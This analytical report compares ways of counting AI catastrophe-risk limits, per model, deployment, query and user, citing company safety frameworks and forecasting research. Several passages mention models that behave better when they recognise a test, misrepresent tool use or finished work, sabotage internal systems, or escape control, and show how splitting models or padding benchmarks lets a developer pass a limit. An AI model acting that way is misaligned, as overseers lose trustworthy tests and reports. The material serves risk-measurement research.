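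Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 requires applicants to use "comprehensive risk metrics" to demonstrate an appropriate level of safety for most accidents beyond the standard set that every plant must be designed to withstand. The applicant proposes both the metrics and their performance objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). K&L Gates adds that the risk assessment should cover the combined effects of several modules. Gordon and colleagues describe the new approach as using Level 3 measures, which concern harm to people rather than damage to a core.

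This flexibility suits an industry with many untested designs, and measuring harm to people makes it easier to count every reactor on a site. But the flexibility also gives developers more influence over the unit the NRC uses to judge them. If one applicant proposed a risk per module and another a risk per plant, their figures would not be comparable until someone converted them. An AI regulator that let each company propose its own measure would face the same problem, and people agree far less about what counts as one model than about what counts as one reactor.

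## Limits per model and per deployment

The main argument for limits per model and per deployment is that a developer controls whether it releases a model, but not how many people will try to misuse it. These limits apply while the developer can still decide not to release the model. They are also easier to plan around, because a developer knows how many releases it is planning but can only forecast how much people will use them. Companies do sometimes withhold models. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up with development.

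Hidden flaws are another reason to count models, because a flaw comes with the model and the total risk from it levels off as usage grows. One of the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term roughly means dangerous tendencies that run through all of a model's behaviour and that testers have missed. The claim is in effect an estimate of the probability of a flaw, given in words instead of numbers. Anthropic bases it partly on experience with its earlier models, the kind of evidence that Strigini and Povyakalo suggested for software.

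However, a limit that starts counting at release misses earlier internal use. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 inside the company before releasing it. By July 2026 it also had an internal "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest named model at the time, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company didn't plan to release Model 2, so a limit per public release would not cover it.

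### What current rules judge

Under the EU's code of practice, companies judge whether risk is acceptable for each model. Commitment 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, has them set criteria for acceptable risk and determine whether the risks "stemming from the model" meet them. They then decide whether to go ahead with developing the model, putting it on the market or using it, although their report on the model is due only before it goes on the market. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies that the safety chapter is for providers of models and doesn't apply to AI systems, which are the products that companies build with models.

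OpenAI's rules apply to "covered systems". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. A system with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A system with Critical capability also needs them during development, according to the full wording quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). So the Critical requirement can apply to a system that OpenAI never deploys.

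Google DeepMind uses both units, with capability levels that apply to a model and an approval that applies to a deployment. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which frontier models could pose severe risks. When a model reaches one, a company governance body has to approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) before general release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary.

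OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single company document that describes how OpenAI manages catastrophic risks under California's SB 53. The law sets no numerical probability, so it gives regulators no figure to divide among models or deployments.

### Anthropic's reports on all its models at once

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company offers publicly on a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports, including any that carry out large-scale research without human involvement. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, assesses the company's activities as a whole and is "not scoped to a single AI model". In April, Anthropic published a separate report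 on only one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

In the periodic reports, the unit is everything the company has in service on a given date. A company that releases six models instead of four gets no extra allowance, because one judgement covers them all. This is like changing the unit from a single reactor to the whole site. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) uses the same unit when it agrees that catastrophic risks from the "July 15th models" were low.

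A report's date doesn't show what period its risk ratings cover, though. Anthropic (2026) introduced the reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the overall ratings are phrases such as "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". These phrases don't specify whether the risk is for the next three months, the next year or the whole time the models stay in service. Nobody could add up a year's ratings to check them against an annual cap.

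The reports also leave gaps between coverage dates. The August report covers models as of 15 July, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. A model that came out just after one coverage date could wait about seven months for the next full report. To fill this gap, Anthropic separately analyses a new public model if it is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. It does the same for an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. A single model can therefore still trigger an analysis, even though the overall judgement covers the whole company.

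### What counts as one model

Anthropic's September 2026 release shows how hard models are to count. The *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Training also produced a "helpful-only" version without safeguards and a series of snapshots. The release is one model if a regulator counts final weights, two if it counts names, and many more if it counts every version.

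If each set of weights counts as a separate model, a company can't get around a limit by renaming a product. But the weights change whenever a developer revises a model or fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular purpose). Some of these changes matter. In February, Anthropic separately assessed a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests, as well as Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most changes are probably trivial, and a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could have thousands of slightly different versions.

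Counting only significantly more capable models avoids the trivial cases. Anthropic uses this test to decide whether a new public model needs its own analysis. It compares the new model with those it has already analysed, so a series of small improvements would eventually require a new analysis. However, a variant can be riskier without being more capable. For example, a model that refuses fewer requests may know no more about biology than the original, but it would be more useful to an attacker.

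New tools raise the opposite problem, because a model keeps the same weights when it gains the ability to run code or move money. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this with thresholds of "capability or usage". Its threshold for misalignment covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a model could cross it simply because the company gave it more access. It seems simplest to count such a change as a new deployment of the same model.

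A count also needs a start and an end. Starting the count at the first internal use would include Model 2. The end depends on the hazard. If a company retired a model years ago but kept the weights, a thief can still take them. Under Commitment 6 of the EU code, companies protect a model's weights until they securely delete them or make them public.

### Splitting and merging releases

The reference case has four models in year one, so a limit of 1 in 40,000 per model permits a total risk of 1 in 10,000. In the table, the limit stays the same and only the rule for counting models changes.

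| What counts as a model | Models counted | Total risk permitted, in ten-thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| Each family of similar models, with two models per family | 2 | 0.5 |
| Each original set of weights | 4 | 1 |
| Each of two named configurations per set of weights | 8 | 2 |
| Each original and its eleven monthly revisions | 48 | 12 |
| Each original and 1,000 customer fine-tunes | 1,004 | About 250 |

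The last rule permits a 2.5 percent chance of catastrophe, 250 times the original total, even though the developer has released nothing new.

A developer could use splitting to meet a limit it would otherwise exceed. Suppose one model carries a misuse risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, twice the limit. The developer offers the same weights under a second name and moves half its customers to it. Each "model" now carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 and meets the limit, although the total risk is still 1 in 20,000.

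This doesn't work for a hidden flaw in the weights, because either both products have the flaw or neither does. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 20,000 and both products are used enough to trigger it, each has the full risk and both exceed the limit. The total risk is still 1 in 20,000, so adding the two figures would overstate it.

Merging models lowers the permitted total if they share one allowance, but current rules mostly let companies merge the evidence. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* allows a single report for several models if the company's risk assessment for one makes no sense without the others. It also lets a company skip independent outside evaluation of a model if the company demonstrates that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and justify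 each grouping.

Sharing evidence between models saves work, but it is least reliable for hidden flaws. If tests missed a flaw in the first model, similar scores wouldn't rule one out in the second. If twelve versions count as one model and the developer assesses only the first, the changes in the other eleven go unassessed. A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring a new assessment for every materially different version, while making all versions and configurations of a model share one allowance.

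### One model in several deployments

The same weights can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat site, where the model receives extra safety instructions. Outsiders can already see three deployments of the September model: Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted users, and a security product that runs on Mythos but is open to every Anthropic Enterprise customer.

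Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally for research, model training and security, both with and without human operators. Its February report explains why this matters for sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed their work, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely. If models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, it would consider such sabotage "highly plausible". These cases differ in both capability and oversight, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the deployment setting. But the August report treats catastrophic harm from misalignment as less likely in external use than in internal use. The risk from biological weapons is probably higher in external use, because a public chatbot reaches far more potential attackers than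 an internal tool does.

Suppose one of the invented developer's models is deployed in a chat product, through an interface for other companies' software, and as unsupervised agents inside the company. The year-one limits are 2.5 in 100,000 per model and 1 in 100,000 per deployment. The table compares two ways the model's yearly risk might be distributed across these deployments.

| Yearly risk, in 100,000ths | Concentrated risk | Even risk |
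|---|---|---|
| Chat product | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Interface for developers | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Unsupervised internal agents | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Whole model | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Limit per model | Met | Exceeded |
| Limit per deployment | Exceeded by the agents | Met |

A limit per model lets the developer offset the risk from dangerous agents with the low risk from a safe chatbot. A limit per deployment prevents this but lets the model's total risk rise with each new deployment.

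Small deployments can also escape attention. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month lapse in which Anthropic's filters against bioweapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. That would be about 1 in 7,500 of the invented developer's queries in year one, too few to change an average much unless they were far more dangerous than the rest. Contractors may be much less likely than the public to want a weapon, but anyone assessing this deployment separately would have had to check whether its filters were on.

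The main weakness of the deployment as a unit is that it ignores size. A coding tool for a hundred employees and a chatbot for a billion people get the same allowance, and the chatbot's allowance stays the same even if its number of users doubles. Deployments are also easy to split. A developer could describe a chat product in 30 countries as 30 deployments, so a regulator would have to decide which differences in setting or safeguards are large enough to make deployments separate.

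### The deployment window

A deployment also needs a duration, because a model in service for five years has more time to cause harm than one in service for six months. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this duration the deployment window. They want a developer to show that its AI systems are acceptably unlikely to cause a catastrophe during the window, with 0.1 percent as an example threshold. Extending the window requires a reassessment, much as operators in other industries must renew their certificates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to this and related work in their safety frameworks.

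The threshold applies to what Clymer and colleagues call an "AI macrosystem", which includes all the AI models, other software and people that a developer wants to deploy together. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, along with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. The developer first estimates the risk from each part acting alone and then considers how the parts might interact. For example, internal agents might weaken the filters that protect the public chatbot. Separate assessments of the agents and the chatbot could both miss this interaction.

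The definition doesn't fix the length of the window, so the risk the threshold permits each year can vary. At 0.1 percent per window, a developer's yearly limit is 0.1 percent with one twelve-month window, 0.4 percent with four three-month windows, and 1.2 percent with twelve one-month windows. More frequent reassessment would therefore loosen the limit unless the regulator reduced the threshold in proportion to the length of the window.

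Short windows have advantages. A developer's argument that a model can't help with a weapon has to hold until the window closes, even if the model changes or users find better software to combine it with. Users may also together put more effort into getting around the safeguards than the testers did. Clymer and colleagues would have auditors check the safety case continuously and revoke the certificate if new evidence undermined it.

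Risk may not be spread evenly across windows. In a heavily used model, most of the risk from a hidden flaw falls in the first window, whereas misuse attempts continue in every window and may increase. A window also doesn't limit use, so the developer could be serving ten times as many queries in the window's last month as in its first. To account for that growth, the developer would have to schedule reassessments by usage as well as by date.

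### Limits on a single irreversible act

Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives Compton's figure as "slightly less" than one in three million. Other accounts give slightly less than three in a million, which is nine times as high. In either version, "slightly less" suggests that Compton compared an estimate with a maximum, which would make that maximum a risk limit for a single act.

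It isn't clear how much calculation came before the test. Jason Matheny, while director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that physicists showed ignition to be impossible only after the test, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the chance as high as 10 percent. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says instead that physicists at Los Alamos had ruled it out by calculation beforehand and published their findings in 1946. The delay in publication may explain part of the disagreement.

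A probability can describe how unsure people are about a fact, so ignition could be given one even though it was physically impossible. Some critics reject any such probability because a million tests would not have caused ignition once. The risk resembles a hidden flaw that the first use is certain to reveal. Once one test has passed safely, repeating it adds no risk of this kind, but a very different bomb would raise the question again. The appropriate unit is therefore each new kind of act, however often people later repeat it.

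Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three students have proposed a similar calculation for AI. They call the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, the proposal would require this calculation for any significantly advanced AI. It would be harder than Compton's because physicists could work from the known behaviour of nuclear reactions, but no comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do.

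One in three million is 75 times stricter than the invented developer's limit per model. A stricter limit makes sense for a harm that could kill everyone, and Clymer and colleagues also recommend lower thresholds for more extreme risks. But AI companies repeat the act with a different model each time. Six new models a year, each exactly at this limit and independent of the others, would carry a combined risk of 1 in 500,000 a year. With ten such companies, the combined risk would be 1 in 50,000 a year.

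Companies already publish model weights, and they can't recall the copies. The deployment therefore has no end date, so an assessment before publication has to cover every later use of the model.

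## Limits per query and per user

A limit per query, unlike a limit per deployment, accounts for how much people use a model. Most safety tests also report results per query. A typical test sends a model a fixed set of prompts and measures the share of bad responses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on such pass-or-fail shares.

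### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) contains one of the few published limits per query. It set a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries as a criterion for deploying a system. xAI measured this on an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions, which it had built with help from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

The same criterion appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, but not in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. Under the 2026 version, the company reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk and adds "appropriate safety margins", but gives no numbers for either.

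A limit of 1 answer per 20 restricted queries can allow many answers at scale. Suppose one in a million of the hypothetical developer's queries is restricted. In year one, that makes a million restricted queries, and an answer rate just under the limit lets through almost 50,000 answers. In year two, the developer handles ten times as many queries, so the same rates let through almost 500,000 answers, and the developer still meets the criterion.

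For the total risk in year one to stay at 1 in 10,000, each of those 50,000 answers could have no more than a 1 in 500 million chance of leading to a catastrophe. Multiplying the three factors gives the year-one limit per query:

10<sup>-6</sup> (restricted) × 1/20 (answered) × 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> (leads to catastrophe) = 10<sup>-16</sup>

The developer can estimate the first factor from its logs and the second from tests. The third depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer. It may well be tiny, because many people who ask about dangerous pathogens are students or researchers. But nobody has the data to tell 1 in 500 million from 1 in 5 million, a difference that would change the total risk a hundredfold.

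An answer rate of 5 percent can also describe two different models. One might always answer the same 1 in 20 restricted questions and refuse the rest, while the other might have a 5 percent chance of answering any restricted question each time someone asks it. An attacker who asked the second model the same question 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer.

Tests that collect one response per question can't tell these models apart. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, 10,000 times each. With one response per question and randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the questions. Over 10,000 attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of the questions. For the best-behaved model, Olmo-3-7B,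 the share rose from 0.3 percent to 17.9 percent. Commercial products have filters that the open models lack, so the gap may be smaller for those products.

### Forecasting the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use differences between queries to forecast failures that haven't yet happened. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a particular bad behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a chemical weapon. They derive three measures of risk from these probabilities. The table shows these measures for two invented sets of a million queries.

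| Measure | Definition | Every query has a 1 in a million chance | One query has a 63% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1 in a million | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries above a chosen threshold, here 50% | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one bad response if each query gets one response | 63% | 63% |

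Both sets have the same total risk, so a limit on total risk applies equally to both. The other two measures help a developer decide what to do about that risk. Blocking a single query removes all the risk in the second set, but the first set has no especially dangerous query to block.

A test of 1,000 queries will probably include a one-in-a-thousand query but not a one-in-a-million query, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line, and extending this line gives a forecast for rarer queries.

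A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of e<sup>-16</sup>, or about 1 in 9 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of e<sup>-8</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. The exponent has halved, and a straight line implies that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast for the riskiest query is e<sup>-4</sup>, or 2 percent, in 10,000 queries and e<sup>-2</sup>, or 14 percent, in 100,000.

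Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of responses. This measure misses responses that give the same information in different words. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 or more.

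When the tail method used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, 72 percent of its forecasts of worst-query risk were that close. The average error of those worst-query forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method. For aggregate risk, the tail method's average error when forecasting from 1,000 queries was a factor of about 20.

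A developer deciding where to look for problems could tolerate those errors, but they are large for checking compliance with a limit. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to the invented developer's trillion would take nine. They expect the method to work for deployments of billions of queries, but they assume that people's queries after release resemble those in the test.

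Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this assumption can fail badly. They took real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of just 2,050. If a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test, a line fitted to the scores of common prompts can't predict how the model will respond to it.

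One proposed way to reduce forecast error is to change the model instead of the forecast. Researchers tested this in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. They trained the model so that its scores on rare prompts followed the pattern of its scores on common ones. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst case about as safe as direct safety training did. If the approach works on large commercial models, a regulator could ask for models whose risks are both low and easier to predict.

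Measuring small elicitation probabilities has become easier too. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then correct for the change. If a response is 1,000 times more likely in the altered model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. The method helps measure the risk of a known query, but a tester still has to find the dangerous queries.

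### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI reuses real queries instead of inventing test queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with ChatGPT conversations after software has removed identifying details. They delete the old model's last response and have the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new responses for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. They use the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after release.

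Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Simulating deployment also makes tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and nearly all traditional tests. This matters for a limit per query because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

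The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. Many rates hardly changed from the previous model, so overall the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming those rates would continue. The forecasts were more accurate than that assumption where a rate changed substantially.

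Catastrophes are hard to measure this way mainly because they are rare. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If each conversation were a single query, that failure would occur 100,000 times in the invented developer's first year.

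The ChatGPT sample also excludes business customers, access through other companies' software and conversations with attached files. Long agent sessions are harder to replay because the researchers have to simulate the tools' responses as well.

### How many tests a limit per query would need

If a developer runs n independent test queries and none fails, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> when the true failure rate is p, and this chance is about 5 percent when p is 3/n. The test doesn't support a lower figure at that confidence level.

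*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to samples of 100,000 conversations, where a behaviour must occur at a rate of about 0.003 percent to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. The table extends the calculation to the invented developer's trillion queries in year one.

| Test queries without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a trillion queries at that rate |
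|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 3 billion |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 30 million |
| 1 million | 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 3 million |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | 3 |
| 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>-16</sup> | 0.0001 |

The last row is the year-one limit per query. Testing it directly would take as many queries as the developer answers in 30,000 years. Faster growth doesn't shorten the test if the regulator uses an annual cap. In year two the developer answers ten times as many queries, but the permitted rate per query is ten times lower, so the test would again take 30,000 years' worth of queries. In general, confirming an annual limit R takes about 3/R years of failure-free use, regardless of the number of queries per year.

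Aviation has the same problem. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* converts a limit per flight into a limit per input, much as an AI regulator might convert an annual cap into a limit per query. Flight-control software that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. If the probability of failure during the flight must not exceed 10<sup>-9</sup>, the limit per input is 2.78 × 10<sup>-15</sup>, which is 28 times looser than the invented developer's limit per query.

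Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that even with 10,000 copies of a system at that limit running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They also considered repairing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

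Direct testing becomes practical when a system handles few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Similarly, an AI deployment that answered 1,000 queries a year could stay within an annual cap of 1 in 10,000 with a limit of 10<sup>-7</sup> per query. About 30 million tests without a failure would support that limit. This approach might suit a powerful model that a few specialists consult occasionally, but not a public chatbot.

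Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". AI developers also can't run a test in which failure means an actual catastrophe. They can count harmful answers or attempts to deceive, but they have to estimate separately how often these lead to catastrophe.

### From a benchmark score to a year of use

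A benchmark score doesn't show how often people ask the kinds of question it contains. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

rate in use = share of test prompts that the model doesn't refuse × share of real queries of that kind

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and estimate how common each kind of query is from WildChat, the same public collection of conversations that Schwarzer and Niekum used. The last column of the table applies their formula. Yu and colleagues' published results for the last two categories don't match the formula, so the table gives recalculated values.

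| Category | Test prompts not refused | Share of real queries | Harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

On the benchmark, the model was about seven times as likely to answer a prompt about sexual content as one about self-harm. In use, it would give about 800 times as many answers about sexual content as about self-harm, because people ask for sexual content much more often. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real queries as often as test prompts. It also treats every answer as equally bad, although one answer about self-harm may matter more than many about sexual content.

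Yu and colleagues extend the calculation to financial cost. In a test of GPT-4 Turbo, 0.6 percent of attempts to extract copyrighted text succeeded. They assume that 1 percent of queries are such attempts, which gives about 216 failures a year on a platform that answers 3.6 million queries. If 0.2 percent of failures lead to legal action and the average damages are $31,591, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year. A platform with a million daily users and the same failure rate could expect to pay at least a hundred times as much.

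Yu and colleagues also compare two models that scored the same in scenarios about suicide attempts by American teenagers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that American teenagers have about 46,200 such conversations a month with the OpenAI model and 2,300 with the Anthropic one. After allowing for the severity of the scenarios and the quality of the responses, they put the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic one. Both models would still score the same under a limit per query. Yu and colleagues stress that their figures rest on rough estimates of usage and don't count people who were actually harmed.

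The companies know how common each kind of query is, but outsiders usually have to rely on public data. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the company's private data. The public conversations predicted the real rates of bad behaviour to within a factor of about three on average.

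The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of bad behaviour most closely connected to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work. WildChat is probably also a poor guide to dangerous requests, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to agree to publish the conversation. Outsiders might therefore be able to estimate ordinary failures well enough to check a company's claims, but they would need access to its logs to estimate weapons-related queries.

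### When harmless traffic lowers the rate

A rate per query can fall because harmless use has grown, even if the amount of harm is the same or greater. This dilution explains how the invented developer's risk per query could fall by 80 percent while its number of attackers doubled. If its restricted queries also doubled in year two and the model still answered 1 in 20, restricted answers would rise from 50,000 to 100,000 but fall from 50 to 10 per billion queries. The developer could announce the lower rate as an improvement.

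xAI's criterion avoided this problem because its denominator was restricted queries. A billion extra requests for recipes would have made no difference to the result. But a company can dilute a benchmark too. If a model answers 10 of 100 restricted questions, it fails a limit of 1 in 20. Adding 150 questions that it always refuses lowers its answer rate to 4 percent, and it passes. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the questions in advance or having someone outside the company choose them, though developers might then train their models on those particular questions.

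People can also divide a dangerous task into queries that each look harmless. Ten such queries would count as ten safe responses, even if the answers together amounted to instructions for an attack. OpenAI says recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals may be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Its work on this covers self-harm and harm to others, and may later extend to biology and cybersecurity. Counting by conversation or by user would catch some of these cases and some accumulative harms.

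### Users as victims

A limit per user can apply either to the chance that a user comes to harm or to the risk that the average user creates for everyone. The first meaning suits harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because the people exposed to them are the users themselves.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows the difference between counting users and counting queries. It estimates how often conversations showed signs of severe distress, both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

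| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |

For psychosis or mania, the share of users showing signs is seven times the share of messages showing them. A person is counted after one such message, and their ordinary messages lower the share of messages. If the average user sent 35 messages in a week, each affected user would have sent an average of five showing such signs. The two figures for suicide are not directly comparable because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

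ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 percent was about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million, according to calculations in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, an Australian news item. If the 0.07 percent share has stayed the same, growth to 1.2 billion users has since raised the 560,000 to about 840,000. OpenAI also estimated that a model update had reduced inadequate responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. Even with that reduction, the number of inadequate responses would return to its earlier level once such conversations had nearly tripled.

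These percentages measure signs of distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused, and OpenAI warns that they may change as its methods improve. Rare events are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If one message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others will raise about ten false alarms for every real case. If one query in a million is restricted, the same error rate would produce about a thousand false alarms for every real case.

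Most victims of a catastrophe may never have used the system, so a company could keep every user safe and still cause one. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its December 2025 framework, does not distinguish between users and others.

Risk analysts distinguish individual risk, the chance that a particular person is killed in a year, from societal risk, the chance that an event kills many people at once. If a catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people at random from a world population of 8 billion, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 80 billion. That is 40,000 times lower than the American objective of 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> for prompt deaths near nuclear plants.

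If an AI regulator applied the nuclear objective to everyone in the world, it would permit 4,000 deaths a year, the equivalent of four catastrophes that each kill 1,000 people. The objective works for reactors because it protects the small number of people who live nearby. AI's potential victims are spread across the world, so even a very strict limit on individual risk could allow frequent disasters. A limit on catastrophe therefore has to restrict the probability of the event itself.

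### Users as sources of misuse

A limit per user can also concern what people do with the system. For misuse, the number of users measures exposure better than the number of queries does, if a constant share of users are malicious.

This kind of risk is spread unevenly across users, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that all of the invented developer's year-one risk comes from 1,000 people with both the intention and the skill to build a weapon. The average risk per user is 10<sup>-13</sup>, but the risk from each of the 1,000 is 10<sup>-7</sup>, a million times higher. Excluding 900 of them would cut the total risk by 90 percent while reducing the number of users by less than one in a million. Adding a billion harmless users would dilute the average by half but leave the total unchanged.

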